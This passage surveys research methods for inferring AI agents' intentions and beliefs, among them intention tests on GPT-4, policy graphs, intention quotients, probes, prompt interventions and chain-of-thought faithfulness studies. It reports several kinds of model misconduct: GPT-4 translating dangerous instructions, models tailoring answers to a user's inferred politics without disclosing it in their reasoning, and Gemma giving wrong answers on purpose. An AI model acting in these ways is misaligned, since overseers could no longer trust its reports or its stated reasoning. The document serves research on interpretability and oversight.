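Ward and colleagues' first demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. By default, the coin is at the right-hand end of the level. Earlier researchers had found that an agent trained on such levels kept running to the end even when they put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues therefore conclude that this second agent intended to get the coin.

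The two agents would behave much the same on the original levels, but the experiment distinguishes them. It does not test the whole definition. Ward and colleagues point out that this would in principle require checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is not feasible.

Ward and colleagues also tried the definition of intention on GPT-4. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its original answer to make the user seek help.

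In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about a yellow fruit, stopped once the user said the word, and continued if the user said "apple" instead. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". This fits the idea that an agent intends the steps needed to reach its goal as well as the goal itself.

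These illustrations use a handful of responses, and Ward and colleagues count any difference in meaning as a change of policy. They acknowledge that a model's responses can depend on subtle features of the prompt, so a single changed answer is weak evidence.

One of their cases shows how the test can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained dangerous technical instructions, and it did. When the user named what the text described and added that they already knew how to do it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to give the user that knowledge.

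Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, much as the nervous driver did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle, in which case it did not intend to pass on the knowledge. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have passed on the knowledge intentionally.

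On both interpretations, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome but also named the subject. A control prompt could name the subject without claiming that the user already knew about it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, naming the subject would be enough to explain the refusal, and the test would provide no evidence of an intention.

### Inferring intentions from recordings

Sometimes people have only recordings of an agent and cannot experiment on it. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, turn such recordings into a graph. A person first chooses the terms that describe each situation, such as whether there is a storm over the ridge. A program then counts how often the agent took each action in each situation and what happened next. Finally, the person proposes a desire, which consists of an action and the situations in which the agent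 would want to perform it. The agent's intention in state $s$ to fulfil the desire $d$ is

$$I_d(s) = P(\text{the agent goes on to fulfil } d \mid s).$$

If the drone sets off for the ridge on 80 per cent of clear days and gets there on 90 per cent of those flights, its intention to visit the ridge on a clear day is 0.72. The user sets a commitment threshold and disregards any intention below it. With a higher threshold, the agent is more likely to fulfil the intentions that remain, but they explain less of its behaviour.

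Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve onion soup. They recorded 1,500 games for each graph and proposed desires such as putting an onion in the pot and serving soup. In a cramped kitchen, the graphs showed that a pair of trained agents had divided the work, with one cooking and the other serving.

The graphs can also explain why an agent hesitates. In one situation, an agent held a dish in front of finished soup, but its intention to serve was only 0.505. Its partner, which imitated human players, was standing near the dishes and often picked one up. The partner would then get stuck holding the dish and stop cooking, so about half the time the agent let the partner serve instead.

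The method cannot explain actions that the agent never took during recording, and it depends on the terms chosen at the start. As Montese points out, a high score may also only mean that the outcome is easy to reach. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) describes a check that uses the graph to control an agent and compares its performance with the original agent's. Gimenez-Abalos argues that if the two perform equally well, the graph's explanations must capture the same processes.

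This conclusion is too strong. Suppose nearly all the storms in the recordings came at dusk, and the graph has a term for storms but none for light. The graph would show a drone that avoids storms, and an agent controlled by the graph would do about as well as the original drone under similar conditions, even if that drone steers by the light.

### How much the agent could have changed

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare what an agent did with the most and the least it could have done to bring about an event. Let $P_\pi$ be the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and let $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy the analyst allows. The *intention quotient* $\rho$ and the *scope of agency* $\sigma$ are

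$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}, \qquad \sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}.$$

The drone in the earlier example visits the ridge on 30 per cent of its flights, and we assume it could avoid the ridge entirely. If it could visit on at most 30 per cent of flights, its quotient is 1 but its scope is 0.3. If it could visit on up to 95 per cent, its quotient is about 0.32 and its scope is 0.95.

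The main example is a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the car's view. If the scope is at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence that the car intended the collision, and one of at most 0.25 counts as evidence that it did not. The car's quotient was 0.73, and its scope was only 0.18 because it had little influence on the result by then.

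They therefore generated similar accidents with changes such as a less slippery road, a more cautious pedestrian or no truck. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope was 0.50, which they count as evidence of intention. They then tested two other driving policies in the same accident, where all three were hard to tell apart. One ended with a quotient of 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which is evidence against intention. The other's quotient was still 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so the result was inconclusive.

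A high quotient can reflect either an aim or a side effect. If driving fast through the crosswalk happens to maximise the chance of a collision, a car that is merely in a hurry gets a high quotient, and so does one whose camera cannot detect pedestrians. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of intention is incomplete because they do not know the agent's beliefs. In a simulation, Ward and colleagues' test could help distinguish the hurried car from one that speeds only to hit the pedestrian. If a collision were certain however the car drove, the hurried car would still speed, but the other would no longer have a reason to.

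The method also needs an accurate model of the environment, which here had about 120,000 states, and a description of the agent as a policy in that model. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes the same measures for deciding who is responsible when an autonomous system causes unintended harm.

### When the information is there but the action ignores it

An agent may act badly because it has a false belief or because it fails to use a true one, and its behaviour can look the same in both cases. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by examining the internals of gpt-oss-20b, a language model with openly available weights. They analysed 3,194 moves from 200 games in which the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid described in text.

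To estimate the model's beliefs, they used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a fact, such as whether the door is open, from a network's internal activity. To estimate how much the model valued each state, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that best explain an agent's choices. If $q$ is the estimated belief and $g(s,a)$ is the value of the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, the *belief–action gap* of the chosen action $a$ is

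$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(s,a)\big].$$

If the drone has heard no alarm, it gives a storm a probability of just under 3 per cent. With the earlier payoffs, the ridge is then worth about 7 on average and the valley 5, so a drone that takes the valley has a gap of about 2. Not knowing the weather loses the drone a further 2.8 on average. Okcu and colleagues measure this loss separately because it comes from the agent's uncertainty, not from acting against its beliefs.

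They took each measurement twice, once when they forced the model to move immediately and once after it had written out its reasoning.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy: holding the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe accuracy: door open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe accuracy: exact location | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe accuracy: location within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |
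| Belief–action gap, all moves | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief–action gap, states not used to train the probes | 0.316 | 0.199 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its estimated beliefs more closely, even though those beliefs had become harder to decode. A clearer representation of the grid is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on estimates of what the model valued. For unfamiliar states, these estimates predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may therefore come from poor estimates. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. This evidence is more direct, but three cases can only illustrate the problem.

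Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text contained an explicit commitment to a move. The preference had settled before that commitment in about 99.9% of these decisions, typically 523 tokens earlier. Changes of preference had little to do with the beliefs the model reported. Of 682 such changes, only 14 came with a change in whether any of six reported beliefs was correct.

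They then tested what controlled the model's choice of move. When they gave the model part of its reasoning from another decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made. Adding one sentence stating that the second-ranked move was correct switched the choice in every case where the model's confidence was below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it was at least 95 per cent. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice less than 10 per cent of the time.

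Edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a given move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a push in a random direction. Replacing all the activity over the last dozen tokens of reasoning worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

The written reasoning clearly influences the choice, but a sentence that names a move may work as an instruction rather than by changing a belief. The internal edits targeted signals related to the move, not the probes' readings of the key or the door, so they are not equivalent to deleting *storm(ridge)*. An equivalent test would alter the internal trace of a belief and see whether the move changes. Okcu and colleagues also caution that other edits might succeed where theirs failed.

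### Removing the fact that should decide the action

A belief is easier to delete when it is written in the prompt. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gives language models an event description with separate fields for reasons, memories and vetoes. The model must choose one of six responses, such as option A, option B, a veto or a delay. Before changing one field, Jia decides which response should follow, but does not tell the model. The state is *causally bound* to the action if the response changes with the decisive field but not with irrelevant ones.

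Jia ran this test on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Mistral-7B, with 126,000 responses from each. Across 240 combinations of model, set-up and type of task, the correct fields led to better choices than no fields in 238, and to better choices than fields from another event in all 240. Choosing responses at their usual frequencies did worse in 236, so the models had not just learned which responses are common.

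When Jia removed all the decisive information from the prompts of the largest Qwen model, its accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.037. Removing it less thoroughly, across all four models, lowered accuracy by only 0.041 on average, presumably because the models could still work out the answer from what was left. An inspector who deletes *storm(ridge)* from a drone's prompt should therefore check that the controller's warning is gone too. Otherwise the drone may still keep to the valley because of the storm, and the inspector will wrongly conclude that the storm played no part.

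In a further experiment, two commercial models were perfectly accurate when given only the decisive field, while the best prompt without it reached an accuracy of 0.208. The field contained a code for the correct response, so the models only had to follow it, whereas the drone has to work out from a storm and a goal that it should take the valley. When the field belonged to a different event, one model still followed it 96 per cent of the time and the other 53 per cent. A program outside the model delayed the response if the field came from another event, which reduced both figures to about 3 per cent.

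Jia also tested whether binding predicts success on a more realistic task, in which six models had to find the files responsible for 300 reported software bugs. A predictor based on the model's identity, its confidence and similar information predicted whether a correct file would be among the model's top three with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure) of 0.873. Adding the binding score raised the AUC to 0.935. The test covered finding the file but not fixing the bug. Jia stresses that "causal" here refers to the experimenter's changes to the prompt, not to a mechanism inside the model.

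### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The usual way to test whether this reasoning reveals the actual reasons for an answer is to plant a hint. *CRoS* (2026) selects open-ended questions that a model answers correctly, then adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer. Among the answers that change to the suggested one, it counts how many come with reasoning that acknowledges the hint's influence.

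*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models often followed a hint without mentioning it, and others in which they kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also mentions findings that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues published a broader study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, which tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 prompts that revealed the user's preference. For instance, a model might have to advise on a county board's vote about resettling refugees after seeing signs that the user was liberal or conservative. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's emails, and either stated the preference or left the model to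 infer it. Among answers that matched the preference, they measured how often the model had stated in its reasoning that it would tailor the answer to that preference.

This decision appeared less often in every model's reasoning when the preference came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues also measured the share of all answers to prompts with a preference that followed the preference without the decision appearing in the reasoning. This share was higher with tools for every model, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points. If the same holds for facts about the weather, the reasoning of a drone run by a language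 model would be least informative about the influence of its detector, which is a tool.

These comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. Two language models judged the reasoning, and one found more stated decisions than the other for every model tested. Answers matched the preference in only 43 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. Each question had two sides, so some of these matches were probably coincidences, and in those cases there was no tailoring for the reasoning to mention. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model did not commit to an answer when the cue was absent.

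If a model's stated reasoning leaves out a cue that influenced its answer, that does not prove the reasoning is misleading. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Zaman and Srivastava, who suggest that a model may omit an influential cue because it can write only a limited amount. Acknowledging a cue also does not prove that the cue affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares whether a model acknowledged a cue with an internal measure of the cue's effect. The correlation was 0.006 over 30 cases and 0.58 among the nine in which the cue had changed the answer, but with only nine cases the higher figure could easily be chance.

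### A new belief, an instruction or a role

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that changing a prompt may lead a model to play a role, whereas experiments usually assume that the new wording changes only one belief or outcome. When the language model Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, and Smith and colleagues think the prompt really changed its belief. But when a prompt cast Gemini as a secret agent hiding a security breach, the model described its own rigid posture as if in a novel, and in scenarios of this kind it almost always dropped the role when told that it could stop. A model can also take a description as an instruction. Gemma, asked to answer a dangerous question with a single letter, often gave a wrong letter and then openly explained that it had done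 so on purpose. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone.

Smith and colleagues trace the difficulty to the way people attribute beliefs. If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often infer what it believes. An animal's basic drives are fairly clear, but we are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so several combinations of the two may predict its behaviour equally well. Smith and colleagues think there may be no fact about which combination is right. In a plain conversation, there are also no actions to compare with the model's words.

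Suppose a drone run by a language model takes the ridge after someone adds "the sky over the ridge is clear" to its prompt. It may have formed a new belief, or it may have taken the sentence as a suggestion to fly there. One way to separate these is to vary the goal as well:

| Goal | Told that there is a storm over the ridge | Told that the ridge is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination safely | Valley | Ridge |
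| Photograph a storm from close by | Ridge | Valley |

A drone that combines the reported weather with its goal should follow this pattern. A drone that instead treats "clear" as permission to take the ridge and "storm" as an order to avoid it will choose the same routes in both rows. But a drone that is only role-playing could also follow the pattern, because consistent role-play would produce the same choices. Smith and colleagues suggest that studying agents that take real actions might help, although those agents' behaviour often has more possible explanations.

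The objection is weaker for an agent built from separate parts. A storm detector that takes only images as input can't process a darkened picture as an instruction, and deleting *storm(ridge)* from a BDI program's belief base doesn't change its list of goals.

### Telling the drones apart

Each kind of test supports a different claim about why the drone took the valley:

| Test | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
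|---|---|---|
| Guarantee the delivery | The drone flies for the sake of the delivery | Why it chose this route, and whether the guarantee also changed its goals |
| Build a policy graph | From this situation, the drone usually goes on to reach the valley | Whether it aims to, and which features of the scene it responds to |
| Calculate the intention quotient | The drone did nearly all it could to reach the valley | Whether that was its aim or a side effect |
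| Train a probe | The network contains information about the storm | Whether the route depends on it |
| Change a fact in the prompt | The route depends on that text | Whether the text works as a belief, an instruction or part of a role |
| Read the written reasoning | The model mentioned the storm | Whether the storm changed the route, and what the model left out |

Suppose the drone writes *storm(ridge)* only for its log and actually responds to dim light, and the storms so far have come at dusk. A probe may well find a storm signal in its network, a policy graph will show it avoiding storms, and any explanation it writes may mention the storm. To show that the drone acts on the light, we can delete the log entry, which won't change its actions, and darken a picture of a clear sky, which will.
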